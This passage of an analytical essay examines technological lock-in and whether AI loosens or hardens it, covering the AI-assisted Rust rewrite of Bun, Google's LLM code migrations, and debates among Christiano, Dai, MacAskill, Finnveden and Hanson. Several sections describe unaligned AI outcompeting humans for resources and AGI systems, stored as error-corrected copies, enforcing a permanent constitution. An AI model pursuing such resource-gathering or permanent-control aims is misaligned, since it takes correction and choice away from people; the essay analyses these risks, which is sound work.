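It is less clear whether fast growth meets the condition. AI may let people switch more quickly, but faster growth usually raises interest rates. If the interest rate doubles, users have to adjust four times as fast to keep the ratio between the two sides of the inequality the same. An established standard may also be so dominant that it lies outside the overlap, in which case history still determines the outcome.

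Expectations can also favour a worse technology as easily as a better one. Krugman's model allows paths on which workers move back and forth between the industries only because they expect each other to. Loosening lock-in therefore gives people a chance to leave a bad standard but also makes a good one less secure.

### What AI does to the cost of switching

The best evidence that AI can make switching easier comes from software. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, in 2021 in a language called Zig. In 2026 he used AI agents to move it to Rust, a more widely used language, in 11 days. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work. His account therefore partly advertises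 his employer's product.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel and rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in about two days. Each change went through two adversarial reviews. Sumner forbade the agents to run slow commands, including Rust's own build tool, and none of the code compiled when they finished. Fixing the roughly 1,600 errors took about 12 more hours.

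Checking the result was harder. In passages that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner asks how anyone can review a change that adds more than a million lines, which would take a person more than 5,000 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. He relied instead on adversarial checks of the code and on a test suite with a million assertions that worked for either language. He also spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems and adjusting their instructions. On 19 July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which suggests that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

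Bun was an unusually easy case because its tests did not depend on the old language, one company owned the code, and users could keep using the same commands. A company without good tests would have to write them first or accept that it wouldn't know what had broken.

Google's experience is less dramatic but closer to ordinary work. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations (changes to existing software) that three developers carried out over twelve months. The developers submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits. A language model generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits, and people wrote the rest. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations by hand.

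That estimate should be treated with caution. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) defines success as saving at least half the time for the whole job. Its figures for completed migrations come mostly from historical data, but some figures for unfinished ones are extrapolated from engineers' estimates. People at Google also review the model's code just as they review other people's, so review makes up a growing share of the remaining work as writing the code takes less time.

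Halving the cost of software work could make some reversals worthwhile. In the ten-firm example, switching was not worthwhile because it would cost 950,000 dollars and gain only 900,000. If AI halved the 500,000 dollars for conversion and the 150,000 for development, the total cost would fall to 625,000 and the firms should switch. Nearly half of that is the 300,000 dollars for coordination, which AI coding tools don't reduce. Even if conversion were free, no firm would gain by switching until four of the other nine had switched, compared with five before.

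*SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, describes the same obstacle in real projects. It notes that migrations typically face stronger compatibility and rollout constraints than other rewriting, because outside software and many people's pending edits have to be updated along with the code.

Hardware might also become easier to change. In the position paper *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Nvidia researcher Sankaralingam (2026) claims that automated search could cut the time for designing a chip's architecture from many months to a few weeks. In 165 trials, AI agents received a design problem without its published solution. They produced a workable idea in 95% of the trials and rediscovered the published solution in 32%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models may have seen the published solutions in training.

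Even if Sankaralingam is right about the design time, factories would still need time to make the chips. He also argues that quick design would let engineers fit chips to the programs people run now, instead of guessing what they will run years later. That would reduce the risk of guessing wrong but could also tie new chips more closely to today's methods, the problem that worried Hooker.

AI coding tools do even less for physical equipment. They can rewrite the software that controls a gas power station but cannot turn the station into a solar farm. Robots might eventually make construction much cheaper too, although the evidence on software doesn't show that they will.

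### When each case holds

Fast growth loosens lock-in most where new equipment doesn't have to match the old and a single owner can decide to change. A company's internal software often meets both conditions, and AI is already making it cheaper to convert. Growth hardens lock-in where every new user has to adopt the existing standard, unless users can switch quickly and the market is split evenly enough that they will switch if they expect others to. It also hardens lock-in where a technology's faults take longer to appear than the amount in use takes to double, because most users will have committed to it before anyone knows about the faults.

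Even where growth loosens lock-in, it does so only while it continues. If a stock doubles every year and then stops growing, seven-eighths of it is less than three years old. Whatever people chose in those last few years makes up nearly the whole stock until it wears out, which for a gas power station takes thirty years or more. No stock of buildings or power stations can keep doubling for long, because land, fuel and money are limited. The choices people make shortly before a boom ends may therefore bind later users more tightly than the choices they made when it began, and people in the middle of a boom can't easily tell when it will end.

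## Could later human deliberation undo early technical choices?

Even the power stations built at the end of a boom eventually wear out, and the people alive then can build something else. On an optimistic view, early technical choices are therefore unimportant in the long run, because later people can rebuild whatever they dislike. They will be richer, so the same conversion cost will take a smaller share of their income. They will have seen how the technology turned out. They will also have better tools, perhaps including AI that does most of the conversion work.

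Economic growth makes an early choice more affordable to reverse only if the installed base grows more slowly than the economy. Suppose that reversing a choice would cost 5% of a year's output today, that the cost rises in proportion to the installed base, and that the economy grows by 3% a year. After fifty years, the cost would be 1.1% of yearly output if the base stayed the same size, 5% if it grew as fast as the economy, and about 8% if it grew by 4% a year.

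Later people will also have fifty years of experience with the technology they kept and almost none with the one they passed over, so they may know exactly what is wrong with the first and still have to guess about the second. The premise about tools is the strongest of the three, at least for software, as the 11-day conversion of Bun suggests. But the argument also assumes that later people will control the necessary resources, be able to agree, and still want to change.

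### Who will control the resources

A rich society may already have promised its wealth to someone, as Pakistan's government had promised payments to its power stations.

MacAskill describes a much more extreme case, in which star systems are far easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Auctioning them would favour whoever was richest at the time, and "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful. He acknowledges that past periods when defence had the advantage, such as the age of castles, ended when someone invented a better way to attack.

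Christiano's answer to the problem of control is that aligned AI can gather flexible influence for people while they decide what they want, provided it can match whatever an unaligned AI does. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that different goals need different resources. An unaligned AI might use up things that people would later value to get things that only it values, and if the aligned AI did the same, people would discover their real goals too late. Dai withdrew this objection as he made it, because Christiano intended the arrangement to end before people had used most of the universe's resources, say within 1,000 years. That is a good answer for distant stars, but 1,000 years is long enough to burn all the accessible oil on Earth.

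Dai also asked what would happen if people failed to notice that something was valuable, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano replied that they would not have to notice. If they expect their rivals' resources to be more useful than their own, an AI serving them well will gather the same kinds of resources as their rivals. It would find its strategy by the same methods as the unaligned AI, without having to watch and copy that AI.

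Dai answered with a chess analogy. Someone playing against a superhuman AI may know that the opponent is taking better positions, but can use this knowledge only by letting their own AI choose every move. Christiano had already said he had little time to continue, and the exchange ends there.

A lack of understanding could seriously hinder later attempts to reverse technical choices. A government that lets AI systems design its electricity grid might keep its full share of influence but understand the design too poorly to know which parts it could safely change.

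Dai's other objection concerns patience. Christiano accepts that an unaligned AI that spends everything on future influence could gain on humans who spend a tenth of their resources that way. An AI that started with 1% of the world's resources might end up with 10% of the influence. He thinks this would happen only once. Dai replied that it might happen repeatedly if people's preferences are inconsistent over time, as with someone who always plans to start saving next year. Losing a tenth of its share every decade would leave a group with only about 35% of it after a century, compared with 90% after a single loss. Christiano did not answer this directly, though he said elsewhere in the discussion that he worried about people neglecting the long term and about AI giving them new ways to do so.

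Dai suggested that some important decisions might have to be made early, before people or their AI systems have done much thinking, because committing first is an advantage in some kinds of bargaining. Finnveden replied that only thinking relevant to the bargain would use up the time available before committing, so working out a better cooling system for computers, for example, would do no harm.

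### Agreeing on a change

AI might make it easier for people to switch together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. The southern railways needed a cartel with inspectors to change their gauge, and a trusted AI system might similarly enforce an agreement between groups that do not trust one another.

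Such an agreement would be hard to set up between countries. MacAskill points out that each side would have to verify that all of the other's military and law-enforcement AI obeyed the treaty, which would require understanding the inside of AI systems much better than people do now. The same enforcement could make a bad agreement permanent, so he recommends giving new laws and institutions an expiry date.

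### Whether later people will want to change

People who grow up with a technology may like it because it shaped their preferences. Someone raised in a suburb without buses may see no reason to want them. In that case nobody will try to reverse the early choice, however cheap that would be.

Christiano is not very troubled by ordinary changes in values between generations. He argues that present values are the result of many generations giving way to the next, and he would want his successors to have the same freedom. He worries more about changes far outside past experience, such as those genetic engineering might cause. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of AI systems and perhaps of their own children. People may also learn to make their own beliefs permanent, so that a zealot could ensure that no evidence could change his mind.

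It is hard to tell whether a population that likes its technology is locked in or has simply made a good choice. A reasonable test is whether people can still try the alternative and hear the arguments for it. The Swedes who voted against driving on the right could see it working in Norway. By contrast, people who have used only one kind of system, and whose teachers and advisers were trained on it, may not know what the alternatives offer.

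### How AI could make outcomes last

MacAskill thinks societies have changed so much in the past partly because people die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably follow their wishes. AGI could remove these limits. In his main example, a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution forever trains an AGI to enforce it, puts police and military machines under the AGI's authority, and stores copies of it in several places. Whenever people doubt whether the AGI's successors still follow the original goals, they can reload the first version and ask it.

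Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why the copies need not decay. A computer can store the same information several times and use whatever value most copies have. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given point, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, this falls to about 1 in 100,000. Natural disasters pose little threat if the copies are spread around the world.

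Stored values could still drift as an AI system learns. The three writers suggest resetting systems often, having fresh copies judge difficult cases, and taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. Voting would not correct a mistake that all the copies share. As a last resort, an institution could ban any thinking that might change its mind, including philosophy. The writers consider the arguments about storing information and fending off threats solid, but are less sure that anyone can give an AI system the intended goals and keep them stable.

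They think it more likely than not that an institution with worldwide dominance could keep a society stable for a trillion years, unless that society met aliens. They are not predicting that anybody will build such an institution.

Evidence is mixed on how much the deaths of leaders contribute to political change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that leaders' deaths were by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found in an analysis that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Rivals and rebels remove most dictators before old age does, so a long-lived ruler would also need to get rid of those threats to stay in power.

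MacAskill describes how rulers could reach permanent lock-in in stages. They could secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and use those 20 years to secure 40 more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity and thinks it is probably already possible to reach, even though the technology for permanent lock-in does not exist yet.

Whether the process lasts depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the rulers have only a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take a little over 10,000 years, and they are almost certain to fail eventually. But if the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves with every stage, they have about an 81% chance of never failing. Each stage must therefore be safer than the last as well as longer.

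### When a technical standard becomes a means of control

These mechanisms differ from the ones that held typists to QWERTY. If all IPv4 users could move to IPv6 together at no cost, they would have little reason to stay. Under an AGI-enforced constitution, the enforcers would prevent a collective change, or people would not want one because someone had designed their preferences. Control and stable goals would sustain the lock-in in these cases, and increasing returns to adoption would contribute little.

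Fixed costs are one source of increasing returns here. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that, after AGI, leaders may need much more stable institutions just to survive their own lifetimes, because technology and politics would change so fast. Once they have paid for systems that vet every important AI, keeping them for another thousand years may cost little extra. MacAskill similarly expects governments to build surveillance systems to stop people making biological weapons, and notes that such systems also protect whoever is in power.

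A technical standard seems most likely to give someone lasting control when they can alter it or shut others out of it, and when the police, the army or the money supply depends on it. Nobody could gain such control through Stephenson's railway gauge, because anyone could lay track to it. The US Defense Department had such power over the ARPANET, since it could disconnect any computer that did not switch protocols. An AI treaty that relied on special chips to monitor compliance would give similar power to whoever controlled the chips.

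Even then, users who can still leave a standard will look for alternatives. Most international banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network that is valuable because nearly every bank is on it. Russia began building its own network in 2014 after threats of exclusion from SWIFT, and in 2022 the European Union ordered SWIFT to cut off several Russian banks. China also has a payment system that reduces its dependence on SWIFT. Neither system has replaced SWIFT, but the threats and the cutoff gave other countries a reason to pay for an alternative. An owner who could also forbid alternatives would not risk losing users this way.

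### Hanson's criticism and the role of competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that the book mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the other, many groups compete until the values best suited to competition become the most common. Hanson thinks MacAskill's most dramatic claims depend on a takeover, and that the only scenario in the book that could produce one is an AI very quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity. He doubts that scenario.

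Hanson also argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, yet their values often change. Computer programs can last for ever but "rot" as the systems around them change, so somebody has to keep adapting them.

This is a good criticism of the simple version of the argument. Error correction preserves a program exactly, but an exact copy may be useless in a world that has changed. The institutions Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would address this by checking each adaptation against the original or by stopping the surrounding world from changing. The second option would be safe only for an institution with no rivals, because halting its own technology would let them overtake it. In a 2025 essay, MacAskill partly answers the criticism by describing routes that need no sudden takeover, such as treaties and a lasting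 balance of power. These routes still depend on technology that nobody has built.

MacAskill wants humanity to reflect for a long time before it does anything irreversible, and he would limit competition between countries so that the strongest do not decide the outcome. Hanson's most important objection is that any body powerful enough to do this could itself fix values permanently. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under competition.

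The objection is partly right about technologies too. DVD replaced VHS through competition, without anyone having to plan it. A regulator protecting an approved video format could easily have kept the worse product in use. But competition has done much less to replace IPv4.

Christiano's later post *decoupling deliberation from competition* proposes separating people's thinking about what they want from the race for money and power. In the comments, one participant contrasts an optimistic view, in which competition weeds out the few groups that make bad mistakes, with a pessimistic view, in which nearly every group makes them and progress is impossible without competition. The participant saw little empirical support for the fear that permanent backsliding would be widespread. However, few societies in history have lacked serious rivals, so there is little historical evidence about what would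 happen to such a society.

People may also resist a technology before it becomes entrenched. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which society gradually and irreversibly hands its decisions to AI. He objects that they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could stop the process, such as organised opposition. He expects some paths to branch or reverse. This corrects a real omission, but he illustrates it with historical analogies and does not estimate how often opposition succeeds. Opposition can also come too late or entrench a different technology.

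### Control before knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industry and daily life have adapted to it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Among other examples, he cites a British Royal Commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

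The dilemma describes carbon lock-in well, but neither half always holds. People sometimes know about the harm early and do little about it. A British government report linked asbestos dust to lung disease in 1930, yet Britain did not ban all use of asbestos until 1999. Control can also remain feasible after a technology has spread. Chemists warned in 1974 that the CFC gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987 and had ended nearly all of it by 2010. It helped that there were few producers, that they could make substitutes, and that most users could carry on as before.

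Because Collingridge did not think better forecasting could solve the problem, he advised choosing technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to correct, and keeping the ability to change them. That ability depends partly on people's skills, which they may lose while the technology still seems to be working well.

### Losing the ability to go back

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this loss by adapting Arthur's payoff equation to people who rely on AI. The benefit of delegating work to AI is

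P(n) ÷ C + r·n,

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from working in the same way as each other user. Unlike in Arthur's model, quality eventually falls with n, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Delegating takes little effort, so each person may still prefer it.

Hila describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by delegating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. The equation alone does not guarantee this. Suppose 100 people do similar work, delegating is worth 8 before any errors spread, and checking the AI's work carefully is worth 5. In the first case below, each person also gains 0.05 for every person who works the same way, counting themselves, and each delegator lowers the value of delegated work by 0.06. In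 the second case, working alike brings no gain, but each delegator's errors lower the value of everyone's work by 0.06, including the work of people who check.

| Situation | Errors harm only delegators | Errors harm everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks | 10 each | 5 each |
| One person delegates, the rest check | 7.99 for the delegator | 7.94 for the delegator |
| Everyone delegates | 7 each | 2 each |
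| One person checks, the rest delegate | 5.05 for the checker | −0.94 for the checker |

In the first case, people who all delegate are stuck like users of an old standard. If they agreed to go back to checking, nobody would have a reason to break the agreement. Only the second case is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person would gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need audits or penalties to enforce it. Hila recommends rules of this kind, including requirements to disclose AI use and to record where information came from.

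Skill loss makes both cases harder to reverse. If people forget so much that checking is worth only 1 instead of 5, universal checking yields 6 in the first case and 1 in the second, in each case less than universal delegation. People could once have corrected the mistake by agreeing to go back to checking. Now going back would make them better off only if they first spent time relearning what they had lost.

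Hila has no data, but a study of doctors in Poland suggests the loss of skill is a real possibility. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors would have regained any lost skill after a few weeks without AI.

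### Paying for rival designs

A government can pay people to keep developing and using an alternative technology. Suppose this costs $10 million a year and reviving the technology after everyone had abandoned it would cost $1 billion. The payments are then worthwhile if the chance of needing the technology is above 1% a year. If there are four equally promising alternatives and the government can afford to support only one, the chance that one of the four will be needed must be above 4% a year.

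The American vaccine programme of 2020 shows the value of a varied portfolio. The government backed six Covid vaccines based on three technologies, and paid for some manufacturing before the trials had finished. Two of the vaccines used messenger RNA, a technology no company had previously brought to market, and were ready by December. A vaccine from Sanofi and GSK, which used an established method, fell behind after a disappointing trial. If officials had backed only the most familiar technology, people would have waited longer. But a vaccine does not improve much as more people use it, so the case offers little evidence about how long a government must support a rival to a technology with increasing returns.

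Variety is more expensive when makers learn by doing. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of output and four designs share 1,000 units equally, the latest unit of each design costs 56% more than it would if one design had all 1,000. Planners may also choose the wrong alternative to support. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors preserved an alternative to light water reactors, but they were expensive and attracted almost no interest elsewhere. Small grants to many designs reduce this risk, though they may leave every design too immature to use.

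### Open interfaces

If everyone can make equipment that fits a system, users can replace one part without replacing the rest. For decades the American telephone company AT&T restricted what customers could attach to its lines. In 1968 the regulator ruled that they could connect other firms' devices as long as these did not harm the network, and standard plugs followed in the 1970s. Answering machines, fax machines and modems then reached millions of homes without AT&T's permission. The modems helped bring people to the internet, a use the regulator had not foreseen in 1968.

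Open interfaces can slow equipment down, as in one of Abraham and Okoli's GPU tests, because a design that works with everything cannot use every special feature of one product. The interface may itself become hard to change, since everyone builds for it. It also opens the system only where the planners put it. The telephone plug, for example, let people choose their own modem, but they still had to use the local company's wires. Like any converter, an open interface can also make the old system comfortable enough to use that nobody switches to a new one.

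### Staged adoption and expiry dates

Acemoglu and Lensman argue for starting with a few sectors so that society can learn about the danger before it commits. Places that adopt a technology later can also learn from those that adopted it first. The drug thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies worldwide around 1960, mostly in countries that had approved it. In the United States, where an official had delayed approval because she wanted more evidence, there were fewer than twenty known cases. Such caution also makes people wait longer for drugs that work.

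Planners learn less from introducing a technology in stages when it has network effects, because a small trial can't show how useful it would be if everyone used it. They could therefore reject a good system. They could also hold back the sectors that would have benefited most.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill also proposes giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date as a safeguard. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. MacAskill suggests the period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, since a great deal might happen in a few calendar years after AGI. His best example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to renegotiate after five years, and had a permanent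 arrangement four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Intelsat's early satellites lasted only a few years, so the members had to buy new ones anyway. An expiry date does less for a technology with a growing installed base, because by each review there is more equipment to convert and more people have jobs that depend on it. A review would help most if the law also required somebody to maintain a working alternative until the review took place.

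### Retained skills

Skills can be lost even when an organisation has strong reasons to keep them. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and most of the experts had left. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, solving the resulting problems cost 69 million dollars.

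Reversal can be easy where people have kept the old skills. In 2023 the Swedish government began paying schools to buy more printed books, after years in which many had moved to screens. It set aside 685 million kronor for the first year, or about 65 kronor per inhabitant. Publishers still printed textbooks and most teachers had used them, so nobody had to reinvent anything. A school system that had been fully digital for sixty years could not have returned to print so cheaply. It is too early to tell whether reading will improve.

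Keeping old skills in use takes time, because people have to practise methods they don't normally need. Doctors, for example, could examine some patients without AI, but they might miss growths that the AI would have found. Nobody can keep every old skill in use, and planners may choose badly. Skills that are useful in an emergency are the easiest to justify, which is why the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, in case satellite signals failed. It is much harder to predict which ways of teaching, diagnosing or programming people will come to value more and want back.

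### A slower pace

Slower development would give people more time to find a technology's faults before most of them had committed to it. MacAskill wants to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and suggests requiring safety tests for AI used in AI development, or international limits on how many chips and power stations people build each year. He thinks most leaders would prefer this to an economy that doubles every six months. But each country would be tempted to race ahead while the others held back, so an agreement would depend on countries being able to detect cheating.

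Researchers have managed a short pause before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because of possible dangers. Scientists largely complied until they agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. The field was small and mostly public, and few people stood to make much money from continuing, so it was much easier to pause than AI.

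A general slowdown also protects whatever already exists. A limit on new power stations would keep old coal stations running longer, and a limit on chips would favour the companies that already had the most. MacAskill acknowledges Hanson's worry that such plans could leave one extremely powerful body in charge. If one country leads, he wants power within it divided among several companies, and he would also accept a coalition of democracies or a fully global project.
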